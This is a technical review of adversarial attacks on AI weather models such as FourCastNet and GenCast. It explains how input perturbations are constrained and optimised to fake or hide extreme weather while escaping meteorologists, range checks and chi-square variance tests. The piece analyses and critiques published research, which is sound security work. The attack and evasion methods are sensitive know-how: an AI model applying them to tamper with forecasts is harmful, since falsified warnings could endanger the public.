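# Stealth constraints on adversarial inputs: few variables, small regions, plausible values and smooth changes

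## What an adversarial perturbation is and who might notice it

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input, computed to make the model's output wrong. If x is the original input and δ is the perturbation, the model receives x + δ. Much of the older evidence comes from image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a small change to a picture can change its label. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, mislabel images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change nobody can see.

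An attacker who wants a change to stay unnoticed must restrict it, usually by altering few variables, staying inside one region, keeping values physically plausible and avoiding abrupt transitions. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets out all four restrictions together for attacks on AI weather forecasts. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), reports no known instance of such attacks outside theoretical settings.

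In an adversarial perturbation, someone has chosen every entry so that the entries all push the output the same way. Random noise is not chosen this way, and weather models cope with it fairly well. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025), for instance, found that predicted hurricane tracks were accurate even after noise was added to the starting data.

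### Goals and knowledge of the attacker

An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier gives x + δ any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives it the label the attacker chose in advance, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat.

A forecaster returns a grid of numbers rather than a label, so the attacker needs a measure of how wrong the forecast is. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) writes the model as g and this measure, the loss, as L. An untargeted attacker looks for the δ that maximizes L[g(x + δ), g(x)], which drives the forecast away from the original. A targeted attacker chooses a desired forecast y′ and minimizes L[g(x + δ), y′]. A semi-targeted attacker only needs the forecast to land between chosen limits. In the paper's example, the attacker wants the forecast to show heavy rain in one farming region and stay unchanged everywhere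 else, so changes outside the region also count against the attack.

The loss can be quite specific. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) draw a box around London and use the negative of the lowest wind speed forecast inside it as the loss. Minimizing this loss raises the forecast wind speed at every point in the box.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if any one input value changed slightly. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access is a more realistic assumption for AI weather models than for many commercial systems because, as Deng and colleagues point out, the developers of most popular AI weather models have published both the architecture and the trained parameters. A black-box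 attack would be slow. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 queries, few by the standards of such attacks, would take about 500 days against an operational model that runs every 12 hours. The attacker could instead train a substitute model and compute a perturbation on it that may also work on the target, which Carlini and Wagner note has worked for image classifiers.

### How large is a perturbation?

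Attackers usually work within a budget, the largest perturbation allowed, and a budget needs a measure of size. Four are common. Three of them come from one formula, the p-norm:

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the sum of absolute changes, setting it to 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance, and letting p grow without limit leaves only the largest single change. The fourth measure, ℓ0, is a plain count of the entries that differ from zero. Here they are for the perturbation (3, 0, −4, 0), with another for comparison:

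| Measure | What it captures | (3, 0, −4, 0) | (2, 2, −2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of changed entries | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | Total change | 7 | 8 |
| ℓ2 | Straight-line distance | 5 | 4 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | 4 | 2 |

The vector (2, 2, −2, 2) is the larger of the two by ℓ0 and ℓ1 but the smaller by ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so calling a perturbation "small" means little without specifying the measure.

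All four measures also do not depend on position. Rearranging (3, 0, −4, 0) into (3, 0, 0, −4) changes the jumps between neighbours but leaves every number in its column the same. A budget in any of these norms therefore cannot by itself confine a perturbation to one region or keep it smooth.

The measured size of a perturbation also depends on the units. The software library *Foolbox* (2017) removes this dependence by dividing each entry by the difference between the largest and smallest allowed values, which are 255 and 0 for a pixel. Weather variables have no such shared range. Surface pressure in pascals runs to about 100,000, and temperature in kelvin to about 300. The usual remedy is to standardise each value by subtracting its variable's mean and dividing the result by its variable's standard deviation. A change of 0.1 then means a tenth of a standard deviation for every variable.

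### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to compute a perturbation is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a set S of allowed perturbations and look for the member of S that makes the loss largest. Each round of the search applies one update:

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇L))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the current input x + δ, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which replaces a perturbation with the nearest one in S.

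Take an ℓ∞ budget of 1, a step size of 0.4 and a current perturbation of (0.8, −0.2, 0.5).

1. Compute the gradient. Suppose it is (2.1, −0.03, −1.7): raising the first value would increase the loss, and raising either of the others would reduce it.
2. Take a step. The signs are (+1, −1, −1), so the perturbation moves to (1.2, −0.6, 0.1). The middle entry moves as far as the others despite its tiny gradient, because the method keeps only the sign.
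3. Return to the allowed set. The entry 1.2 exceeds the budget, and the nearest allowed perturbation is (1, −0.6, 0.1).
4. Repeat from the new point.

A targeted attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step the size of the whole budget.

The loop is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in S, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from two datasets of very small images, a setting very different from weather models. A strong run may also need thousands of iterations, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025).

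### What a weather model takes as input

An AI weather model starts from a gridded description of the whole atmosphere at one moment. *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) uses a grid of 721 by 1,440 points, spaced a quarter of a degree apart, or roughly 30 km at the equator. Each point has values for 20 variables, including wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at several heights. Each variable forms one channel, like red, green or blue in a photograph, so the whole input is about 20.8 million numbers. FourCastNet predicts the state six hours later, then uses that prediction as its next input. A five-day forecast takes 20 of these steps, and the attacker changes only the input to the first.

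The other relevant model is Google's GenCast, which produces 15-day forecasts in 12-hour steps for more than 80 variables (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023, *GenCast*). It is a diffusion model, which means it begins each step with random noise and gradually removes it, guided by the two latest weather states. Repeated runs give different forecasts, and the spread between them indicates how uncertain the weather is. This randomness makes an attack harder, because a perturbation has to work whatever noise the model draws. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) uses GenCast as the baseline for a newer model, FGN.

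Both models were trained on ERA5, a public ECMWF dataset with hourly estimates of the atmosphere from 1979 onwards. ERA5 is a reconstruction, since nobody has measured the atmosphere at every grid point. Stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites provide scattered observations, which forecasting centres merge into a complete grid through a process called data assimilation.

Imgrund and colleagues describe the merging as a search for the grid that best balances two kinds of error. Observation error is the mismatch between the grid and the measurements. It is large if, for example, a thermometer reads 20 °C and the nearest grid point has 0 °C. Background error is the difference between a short-range forecast, made from earlier states, and the weather state later estimated from observations. Neither the measurements nor the forecast is exact, so the resulting starting state always contains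 some error, and a perturbation of similar size can be mistaken for that error.

Centres also screen observations for faults. This quality control mostly uses hand-written rules to check whether a reading agrees with nearby and earlier readings, and whether it is reasonably close to the best available estimate.

Published attacks mostly skip this stage. Arif and colleagues and Imgrund and colleagues compute δ on the finished grid, whereas a real attacker could alter only the observations that go into it. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that they kept their budget low enough to allow for it. It is a separate question whether any set of altered readings would pass quality control and produce exactly the intended grid.

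### Three observers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticize many papers for assuming that attacks must be stealthy and for using a norm to approximate human perception. They ask who will see the input and what that person can compare it with. A change is indistinguishable if a person cannot tell the altered input from the original. If the person never sees the original, the altered input only has to be non-suspicious, meaning that it looks real. Sometimes the change does not need to be hidden from people at all. For example, viewers of a pirated boxing match will tolerate obvious cropping, so the pirate only has to get past the copyright filter.

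Tampering with weather data has three possible observers. One is a person, typically a meteorologist looking at maps of the starting state and the forecast that follows. If someone has altered the observations, the meteorologist has no clean copy of the grid for comparison, but can draw on yesterday's forecast and a trained sense of how fields normally develop. Arif and colleagues think a meteorologist could easily detect an unrestricted attack from how the fields diverge.

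An automatic check applies fixed rules to individual values or small groups of values. It might reject a relative humidity outside 0–100%, or a temperature far from those at neighbouring stations. It does not need the whole map, and it misses anything its rules do not cover.

A statistical test pools many values and checks whether, taken together, they look like ordinary data. Mahendran and colleagues suggest testing for shifts in the input distribution, and Imgrund and colleagues examine a chi-square test for excess variance. Pooling can reveal changes far too small to see on a map. One FourCastNet channel holds about a million values. If their errors were independent and the defender knew the natural variance exactly, added noise a tenth as large as the natural error would raise the variance by 1%, roughly seven times the sampling uncertainty. But neighbouring errors are correlated, and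 Imgrund and colleagues stress that the error variances are neither constant nor precisely known, so a real test would be much weaker.

A perturbation can escape one of these observers but not another, so a description of it as stealthy is incomplete unless it says which observer it escapes. A single grid point at 104% relative humidity fails the range check, but a person glancing at a world map would probably miss it, and it would hardly affect a test over a million values. Faint noise everywhere is invisible on the map and breaks no range rule, but variance tests are designed to detect this kind of change. If the same faint values are rearranged so that the positive ones form a rectangle, the sum of their squares is unchanged, so the variance test is in expectation no more likely to flag them, but a meteorologist may well notice the rectangle.

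### The four constraints

Channel sparsity limits the attacker to changing a few channels. It is meant to make the attack harder for a person to notice, since fewer fields can contain something odd. The idea has no close parallel in the image literature. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colours changes, and consider a measure meaningless if it lets an attacker change one colour but not another. Counting changed channels makes more sense for weather data because each channel is a separate physical quantity.

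Spatial localisation limits changes to a chosen region. This is also meant to hide the perturbation from a person looking at the maps, since maps of the rest of the world do not change.

A physical bound keeps each changed value within the range its variable can plausibly take. Automatic range checks are the main way a value outside that range would be caught, although a meteorologist who saw an impossible temperature would also be alerted.

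A smoothness constraint prevents the perturbation from creating abrupt differences between neighbouring values. It is meant to hide the perturbation from a person who would spot a hard edge or a spike on the map, and from automatic checks that compare a value with its neighbours.

Arif and colleagues' WAAPO attack limits changes to a few variables and small regions, and keeps the values plausible and the changes smooth. These constraints are not designed to evade a statistical test. To evade such a test, Imgrund and colleagues require the changes to each channel to average zero and have a standard deviation well below that of the background error, but they let the attacker change every channel across the whole globe.

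## The case for few variables, one region and smooth edges

Arif and colleagues base their case on a meteorologist who watches a forecast develop. They describe two ways tampering could be detected. The meteorologist could notice the fields drifting away from anything they expect, or the forecasting centre could compare a trial run with the weather that followed and find the forecast wrong. Neither check needs a clean copy of the starting data. An unconstrained attack risks detection by either check because it changes all 20 of FourCastNet's channels over the whole globe.

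An attacker who alters few variables in one region changes only what the false forecast requires. To fake a heatwave in one part of the world, the attacker needs to change only the temperature there and perhaps a few variables closely tied to it.

Confining the change to one region also makes a bad forecast harder to catch afterwards. If the centre scores its forecasts by averaging errors over the globe, a bad forecast for one region changes the score much less than a bad forecast everywhere. Deng and colleagues also call their attack localized, but in their rain example the region is part of the forecast the attacker wants, rather than a limit on where the input may change, as it is in the attack by Arif and colleagues.

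Physical bounds and smoothness matter because one impossible value or sharp jump can reveal the tampering, even if the attacker has hidden everything else well. Temperature mostly changes gradually between neighboring grid points, except at places like coasts, mountains and weather fronts, so an isolated spike looks like a broken sensor and people are likely to investigate it.

This argument does not depend on the perturbation being small. A person reading a weather map notices shapes that weather does not produce and values that are implausible for the local climate, rather than the sum of squared changes over a million grid points. Several degrees of extra warmth over half a continent is ordinary weather. If the warmth fades out gradually and no other map contradicts it, a meteorologist has little reason to suspect it.

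"No other map contradicts it" is the hardest condition to meet, because temperature, wind and pressure depend on one another and an attacker who changes only one may leave the starting state inconsistent. Arif and colleagues seem to accept this for storms, since their examples of moving a hurricane or inventing a storm involve all three variables. They list only temperature profiles and wind patterns as targets for a one-variable attack.

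### How WAAPO works

Arif and colleagues call their attack Weather Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation Optimization, or WAAPO. It is a white-box, targeted attack. Let Z₀ be the starting state, φ_T(Z₀ + δ) the forecast after T steps from the altered start, and t_adv the weather state that the attacker wants the forecast to show. The main loss is the squared distance between the last two:

L_primary = ‖φ_T(Z₀ + δ) − t_adv‖²

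The sum runs over every grid point and channel. If a forecast had only two values, 2 and 5, and the targets were 3 and 3, the loss would be 1 + 4 = 5.

WAAPO enforces channel sparsity and localisation exactly. The attacker picks a set of channels C and a mask M that is one at grid points inside the region and zero elsewhere. After every update, WAAPO sets δ to zero in each channel outside C and multiplies each remaining channel by M, entry by entry.

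For plausible values and smoothness, WAAPO uses two penalties:

L_∞ = Σ λ · max(0, largest absolute value of channel n at step t − ε_n)

L_TV = Σ λ · max(0, total variation of channel n at step t − τ_n)

Total variation, a common measure of roughness, is the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring values. Both sums run over all 20 channels and every step from the altered starting state to the state before the final forecast. The limits ε_n and τ_n differ by channel, and the weight λ is 0.01 throughout.

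Each term is a hinge that stays at zero up to the limit and then rises linearly. For example, the smoothness limit for temperature at 2 metres is about 27,920. A field with a total variation of 27,000 adds nothing to the loss, and one with 28,500 adds 0.01 × 580 = 5.8. The attacker can therefore exceed either limit whenever doing so lowers the main loss by more than it raises the penalty.

The whole attack is then a loop:

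1. Start with δ equal to zero everywhere.
2. Run the model from Z₀ + δ and add up the main loss and the two penalties.
3. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to δ and take a step that lowers it.
4. Set δ to zero outside the chosen channels and region.
5. Repeat from the second step, up to 1,000 times.

Arif and colleagues use Adam with a learning rate of 0.01. Adam is an optimiser that adjusts the step for each value according to that value's recent gradients. Unlike the projected gradient descent described earlier, the loop has no budget that directly limits the size of δ. Adam typically moves a value by up to about the learning rate at each step, so 1,000 steps could in principle move a value as far as 10 standard deviations from where it began. The size of the perturbation therefore has to be measured after the attack.

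### What happened on FourCastNet

The experiments on FourCastNet start from the first sample in a set of ERA5 data from 2018. The model forecasts the weather 24 hours ahead in four steps, and the attacker wants that forecast to show the weather 120 hours ahead instead.

Copying the target from the weather later in the same week guarantees that it is realistic, but also makes it fairly ordinary. Arif and colleagues motivate the attack with false heatwaves and hidden storms, but tests with such targets do not show that WAAPO could produce either.

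The first attack ran without constraints, using only the main loss and letting δ change all 20 channels. On the paper's maps, the 24-hour temperature forecast is closer to the 120-hour target than to the true temperatures at 24 hours. So an unconstrained attacker can override the forecast, at least in this case.

The next attack changed only temperature at 2 metres, still over the whole globe. At first, gradients exploded, the loss jumped around instead of falling steadily, and the optimiser had difficulty converging. Two standard remedies fixed this: gradient clipping, which shrinks the gradient whenever its overall length passes a limit, and a schedule that changes the learning rate during the run. The temperature maps then looked much like those from the unconstrained attack. If changing one channel out of 20 really works nearly as well as changing all of them, channel sparsity requires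 little from this attacker beyond some extra tuning.

Arif and colleagues also report that the attack changed temperature "without affecting other channels". This is true of the starting state by construction, but doubtful for the forecast. FourCastNet computes every output channel from all the input channels together, and the main loss as written rewards the attacker for moving all 20 output channels towards the target. The published forecast maps show only temperature, and a meteorologist might also see changes in the forecast wind or pressure.

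The last attack also confined the temperature changes to a patch of 200 by 300 grid points over South America. The first corner of the patch is at position (1100, 300), and since the grid has only 721 rows, 1100 must be the longitude index. With grid points counted from 0° east and the North Pole, as in ERA5, the patch runs from 85° to 35° west and from 15° north to 60° south. This is a single region but a large one, covering roughly 8% of the Earth's surface, more than twice the area of South America.

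This patch attack partly failed. It changed the forecast over South America, and the mapped differences stay inside that region, but the forecast temperatures there did not match the target profile. Arif and colleagues suggest that spatial mixing inside the model dilutes a local change. The design of FourCastNet makes this plausible. Pathak and colleagues describe how it cuts the grid into small square patches and, in every layer, mixes information between them with a Fourier transform, which represents the whole globe as a sum of waves. A change in Brazil can therefore influence the forecast for Japan within a single step, and unaltered data from Japan can influence the forecast for Brazil.

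A second possible explanation is the main loss, which as written covers the whole globe, so part of the optimisation goes toward changing temperatures in Europe and Asia through values in South America. Restricting the loss to the patch might have given a closer match to the target. Arif and colleagues leave improvements to the patch attack for future work.

All of these findings come from one starting state, and Arif and colleagues present them as maps. They do not report the average error relative to the target, inside or outside the patch, so readers cannot tell how much worse the patch attack did or whether faint changes spread to the rest of the world. They also do not compare WAAPO with a simple alternative, such as pasting the target temperatures directly into the starting field, which would show how much of the effect requires an optimised perturbation.

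### Are the perturbations smaller than noise?

Arif and colleagues compare the size of each perturbation with that of Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every standardised value of all 20 channels. Over the whole grid, the perturbation's ℓ2 length is 0.565 times that of the noise for the one-channel attack and 0.105 times for the patch attack. Arif and colleagues conclude that WAAPO's perturbations are smaller than random noise but do far more damage.

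The trouble is that the noise changes about 20.8 million values, while the one-channel attack changes about a million and the patch attack only 60,000. A perturbation that leaves most of the input alone will have a short overall length even if each change is large. To see how large the changes are where they occur, start with the length of the noise:

0.3 × √(721 × 1,440 × 20) ≈ 1,367

Multiplying this by each ratio gives the length of δ, and dividing by the square root of the number of changed values gives the typical change, as a root mean square:

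| | One channel, whole globe | One channel, patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported ratio | 0.565 | 0.105 |
| Length of δ | 772 | 144 |
| Values changed | 1,038,240 | 60,000 |
| Typical change, in standard deviations | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Compared with noise of 0.3 | 2.5 times as large | 2.0 times as large |

So WAAPO changes the values it touches by two to two and a half times as much as the noise does. Noise restricted to the same values would have had ratios of 0.224 for the one-channel attack and 0.054 for the patch, well below the ratios for WAAPO. The attacks' ratios are low mostly because they change so few values.

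The patch calculation assumes that the attack altered only one channel. Arif and colleagues describe it as a temperature perturbation, which supports the assumption. If the attack had changed all 20 channels inside the patch, the typical change would be 0.13, less than half the noise. The calculation also assumes that Arif and colleagues measured δ in standardised values, like the noise, and that the patch had the stated size.

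The changes look less subtle in kelvin. Temperature at 2 metres has a standard deviation of roughly 20 K when pooled over the globe and the year, because the pool includes both the tropics and the poles. The patch attack therefore alters South American temperatures by around 12 K, and the one-channel attack alters temperatures worldwide by around 15 K. These are typical sizes, and some grid points change by more. A few degrees of warming might pass as ordinary weather, but 12 K over a whole continent is much harder to explain that way.

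The noise is also a poor standard for stealth, because a perturbation could be smaller than the noise at every value and still be noticeable. A standard deviation of 0.3 means about 6 K of independent error at each grid point, which would cover a temperature map in speckle. Pathak and colleagues added the noise to FourCastNet's starting state to produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starts, and did not choose it to be invisible.

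The claim that such noise barely affects FourCastNet rests on the same ensemble and is narrower than Arif and colleagues suggest. Pathak and colleagues averaged 100 noisy forecasts, which cancels much of the noise's effect, and compared the average with a single forecast from the clean start. They note that individual ensemble members typically do worse than the clean forecast. Their published comparison covers only two variables, near-surface wind and the height of a pressure level in the middle atmosphere. Even the average was slightly worse than the clean forecast for the first 48 hours, a period that includes WAAPO's 24-hour forecast. Comparing one attacked forecast with the average of 100 noisy ones therefore exaggerates the difference between crafted and random changes.

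A fairer test would apply crafted and random perturbations of the same size to the same values. *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* (2024) comes closer to this. It compares a fast gradient sign method attack on FourCastNet with random noise of equal magnitude, a deviation of roughly 5%, so the two perturbations differ only in direction. The attack produced a larger forecast error than the noise. This result supports the general point that the direction of a change matters as well as its size, but not the claim that WAAPO's one-channel and patch perturbations are small.

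WAAPO's changes are also large compared with those of its main rival, the attack by Imgrund and colleagues. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) reran that attack with its original budget, which limits the standard deviation of the changes to each variable, across the whole map, to 0.07 in normalised units. Averaged over the whole temperature map in the same way, the typical change is 0.76 for WAAPO's one-channel attack and about 0.14 for the patch attack, roughly eleven times and twice that budget. But the rival attack changes many more variables, and Ueyama and colleagues judged its perturbations to be meteorologically unrealistic, so a low budget does not guarantee realistic changes either.

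### What the penalties limit

Both of WAAPO's penalties apply to the weather field, meaning the perturbed starting state and the forecasts that follow from it, and not to the perturbation δ itself. This is sensible because the meteorologist sees only the fields, so the fields must look natural.

The drawback is that one number for the whole globe says little about one region. Take the patch attack, and suppose that δ were a flat block of 0.59 standard deviations with a hard edge all the way round, which is about the most suspicious shape possible. The border of a 200 by 300 rectangle crosses about 1,000 pairs of neighbouring points. The edge would therefore add at most 0.59 × 1,000 = 590 to the total variation of the temperature field, or about 2% of the limit of 27,920. That limit is the average roughness over a five-day period, so if the starting field happened to be 2% smoother than average,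 the block would incur no smoothness penalty at that step. (Applying the penalty to δ would help, though even then total variation would charge a cliff no more than a gentle slope of the same height.)

A bigger problem is that the limits on extreme values do not match their description. According to Arif and colleagues, each ε is the largest value that its field reaches over a five-day forecast, but 19 of the 20 values in their table lie between about 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the remaining one is 1.87. The most extreme point of a global temperature map should be at least one or two standard deviations from the mean, so a maximum of about a millionth makes no sense in standardised values, and even less in kelvin or pascals. The roughness limits in the same table look reasonable by comparison, with the one for temperature coming to 0.03 standard deviations per grid point.

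The table may contain an error. If Arif and colleagues did run the attack with these limits, the penalty on extreme values was not a physical bound. With ε close to zero, the hinge is always active and the penalty is 0.01 times the largest absolute value in the field. At each step, this penalty pushes only the most extreme grid point toward zero, and only weakly.

Even correct limits would have allowed some values that are impossible for their location. A maximum taken over the whole globe reflects the most extreme place on Earth, which for temperature in early January is probably somewhere in Siberia. The Amazon could then become as cold as Siberia without breaking the limit. An attacker's bound or a forecaster's range check would have to vary from place to place to exclude such values.

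The penalties may also be too small relative to the main loss. The main loss sums squared errors over about 20.8 million values, so a forecast that misses its target by a tenth of a standard deviation everywhere has a main loss of around 208,000. With λ at 0.01, the penalty on extreme values, summed over all channels and steps, would normally be less than ten, so it could hardly influence the result. The smoothness penalty can grow larger because total variation is a sum over a million points, but an excess of 10,000 still adds only 100 per channel and step.

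The smoothness penalty seemed to have some effect. In Arif and colleagues' maps of the patch attack, a coarse patch stands out over the target region without the penalty, while with it the changes are more diffuse and blend into their surroundings. The maps fit the argument about edges well, but they are the only evidence for it. Arif and colleagues do not report whether the two perturbations were equally large or moved the forecast equally far, so the smoother one may have been harder to see partly because it was weaker.

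They also judged the visibility themselves, knowing where to look and what to look for. They did not show the altered maps to any meteorologists or run any automatic check or statistical test on them. Mahendran and colleagues suggest several checks that would suit this attack, including comparing the starting state with earlier states, and individual weather stations with the global state and with other stations. A one-channel perturbation passes any check that covers only the other 19 channels, and a patch over South America passes any check on European data. But if the temperature changes really average around 12 K, comparing the South American values with the latest short-range forecast would probably expose them, however smooth their edges are.

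## The case for a small change everywhere, within natural noise

Data assimilation always leaves some error in the starting state, and Imgrund and colleagues argue that an attacker can hide a perturbation within that error. If the perturbation is much smaller than the natural noise, a defender has no reason to suspect tampering, even if every variable at every point on the globe has been changed. Ueyama and colleagues also cite noise in the observations and uncertainty in the assimilation as reasons weather models are vulnerable to small perturbations.

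A global change also suits the attacker that Imgrund and colleagues consider, who controls the data from one polar-orbiting satellite. Such a satellite scans the whole Earth about every 12 hours, and satellites supply roughly 90% of the data that centres assimilate. This attacker can change every region only slightly, because readings from about 100 other satellites and many ground stations, balloons and ships bring the grid back towards the true values. WAAPO, by contrast, makes large changes to a single variable.

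### The variance constraint

The attacker perturbs both of the weather states that GenCast starts from. For each variable v, the changes must satisfy two conditions:

μ_v = 0 and σ_v ≤ ε

Here μ_v is the mean of the changes to that variable over all grid points, σ_v is their standard deviation, and ε is the budget. The mean must be zero because someone who controls a small share of the data could not plausibly shift a variable's worldwide average.

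After every update, the attack enforces both conditions with a projection:

Π(δ) = (δ − μ_v) · min(ε, σ_v) / σ_v

Suppose the grid has four points, the proposed temperature changes are (0.5, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3), and ε is 0.1. The mean is 0.2, and subtracting it gives (0.3, −0.1, −0.3, 0.1). These values have a standard deviation of 0.224, so the projection multiplies them by 0.1/0.224 and returns roughly (0.13, −0.04, −0.13, 0.04). If the standard deviation were already below 0.1, the projection would only subtract the mean.

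When the mean is zero, the standard deviation is the ℓ2 length divided by the square root of the number of points. The constraint is therefore an ℓ2 budget for each variable, and an ℓ2 budget does not depend on where the changes are.

### Approximating the gradient

GenCast uses 40 denoising steps for each 12-hour forecast. The attack targets the prediction for two days ahead, which requires four forecasts, or 160 denoising steps. Calculating an exact gradient through all of them would take too much computation.

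Earlier attacks on diffusion models pick one noise level at random and denoise from there in a single step. Imgrund and colleagues found the resulting gradients too erratic. The perturbation hardly affects the forecast at low noise levels, where the forecast is almost settled. It can do much more at high noise levels, but its effect then depends heavily on the random noise sampled.

Their attack instead picks two noise levels for each 12-hour forecast, one from the noisier half of the schedule and one from the quieter half. It starts from random noise at the higher level, denoises to the lower level, and then to zero. That makes eight denoising steps over the two days instead of 160. The attack repeats this 50 times, drawing fresh noise each time.

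To see how much this helped, Imgrund and colleagues switched back to a single noise level on a subset of 200 attacks. The change in the forecast fell to 59% of its original size for wind, 72% for temperature and 34% for rain. Removing two refinements to the update steps (momentum and a shrinking step size) reduced the effect by about a tenth or less for wind and temperature, but by nearly half for rain.

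### False extremes in 100 cities

Imgrund and colleagues tested the attack on a version of GenCast with a one-degree grid, which has 65,160 points and more than 5 million values per state. They drew 100 sites at random from the 1,000 most populous urban centres and paired each with a random time in 2022. At each site they tried to make the model forecast extreme wind, extreme heat and extreme rain two days later. They measured success by the median of five GenCast runs.

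To set the threshold for "extreme", they found the largest departure from the seasonal norm at each location in each year on record, took the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima, and averaged the result over the globe. A typical place would see a departure that large about once a century. This threshold is stricter than the one in their summary, which describes extreme weather as the top 1% of measurements at a location.

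The attack reached the threshold with an average noise increase of about 0.08% for wind and temperature, and less than 0.05% for rain. At the maximum budget of 0.25%, it raised the forecast wind speed by 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) averaged over 12 hours, the temperature by 24.6 °C, and the 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm. Attacks on cities far from the equator required somewhat more noise, but still less than the maximum.

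The maximum-budget results show how much an attacker can change a forecast, but a forecast that a city will be 25 °C warmer than expected in two days would attract attention immediately. An attacker who wanted people to believe the forecast would aim for a much smaller change.

The attack can also hide real extremes. Imgrund and colleagues altered the starting state two and a half days before the peak of Cyclone Amphan in 2020, and GenCast no longer forecast heavy rain in the target region. In the intermediate forecasts, the storm released its rain over the ocean, which they considered plausible. For Hurricane Katrina, they moved the forecast landfall away from New Orleans. Their loss included only wind speed, but the centre of low pressure moved as well, so the wind and pressure fields remained roughly consistent.

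The attack on the forecast of the 2006 European heat wave worked less well. It removed the heat from the target region and neighbouring areas, but it also produced forecasts of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in midsummer. Imgrund and colleagues call these temperatures unnaturally mild and suggest aiming for a specific temperature instead of the lowest possible one. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models* (Froelich and Engelke, 2026) reports a related problem with GraphCast, another AI weather model. Standard attacks steered its forecasts of tropical cyclones effectively, but the forecasts had unrealistic gradients of temperature, wind and geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure levels). A perturbation that is invisible in the starting state can therefore still produce a noticeably unrealistic forecast.

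### The chi-square test

To test whether a defender could detect the extra noise, Imgrund and colleagues model the natural background error as random noise with variance σ_b². The attacker adds noise with variance ε², which raises the total variance to σ_b² + ε². A chi-square test checks whether the observed variance exceeds σ_b². They assume that the defender knows σ_b² exactly and that it never changes.

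Whether the test works depends on how many values it pools. Suppose ε is a tenth of σ_b, which raises the variance by 1%. With n independent values, the measured variance has a relative sampling uncertainty of √(2/n). If the defender accepts false alarms 5% of the time, the cut-off lies 1.645 of these uncertainties above the expected variance. To catch the attack 80% of the time, the raised variance has to lie another 0.842 above the cut-off:

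0.01 = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/n)

This gives n ≈ 124,000, nearly twice the number of points on the one-degree grid, so a single variable supplies enough values only if both altered states are used. The requirement grows quickly for fainter attacks, and a rise of 0.1% takes about 12 million values.

Imgrund and colleagues compared their attack with two others, AdvDM, which was designed for image generators, and DP-Attacker, which was designed for robot control. For each attack they estimated the smallest amount of noise that would produce a false extreme, and then how often the test would flag that much noise:

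| Attack | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | >99.99% | 99.92% | >99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

Both rival attacks use a single noise level, so they need more noise to change the forecast by the same amount, and the test usually detects them. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence. But the low detection rates they report are for attacks that only just reach the extreme threshold. The attacks that added 30.7 m/s of wind or 221 mm of rain used several times as much noise and would be easier to detect.

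### What the 0.25% budget means

Imgrund and colleagues base the budget on an attacker with a single satellite. About 100 satellites contribute, so an average one accounts for roughly 1% of the observation error. To be cautious, they set the limit relative to background error, which is typically smaller than observation error, and "limit the increase in noise to just 0.25 %" of the background error's standard deviation.

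This could mean that ε is 0.0025σ_b. It could also mean that the attack raises the total noise from σ_b to 1.0025σ_b. Independent errors add by their squares, so the attacker's own noise would then be much larger:

√(σ_b² + ε²) = 1.0025σ_b, so ε ≈ 0.07σ_b

The two values differ by a factor of 28. The final paper does not give ε as a plain number, but its graphs label the budget as an "increase in noise" and write it with a plus sign, so 0.07 is the more likely value.

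The detection rates are stronger evidence. If ε were at most 0.0025σ_b, the attack would raise the variance by at most 0.0006%. Even a test that pooled 5 million values would have a sampling uncertainty of 0.06%, about a hundred times as large. The test would then flag wind and rain attacks equally often, at its false-alarm rate, but the published rates differ by a factor of 15.

With the larger value, the noise increases of 0.08% for wind and 0.05% for rain raise the variance by 0.16% and 0.10%, which are 2.5 and 1.6 times the sampling uncertainty. A cut-off at 4.4 times the uncertainty would catch about 3% of the wind attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks, very close to the published rates. The match may be partly luck, since the published rates presumably average over attacks that needed different amounts of noise. Still, 0.07 is much more likely to be the intended value. Ueyama and colleagues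 also used a budget of 0.07 when they reran the attack, although they give it in normalised units, which may not be background errors.

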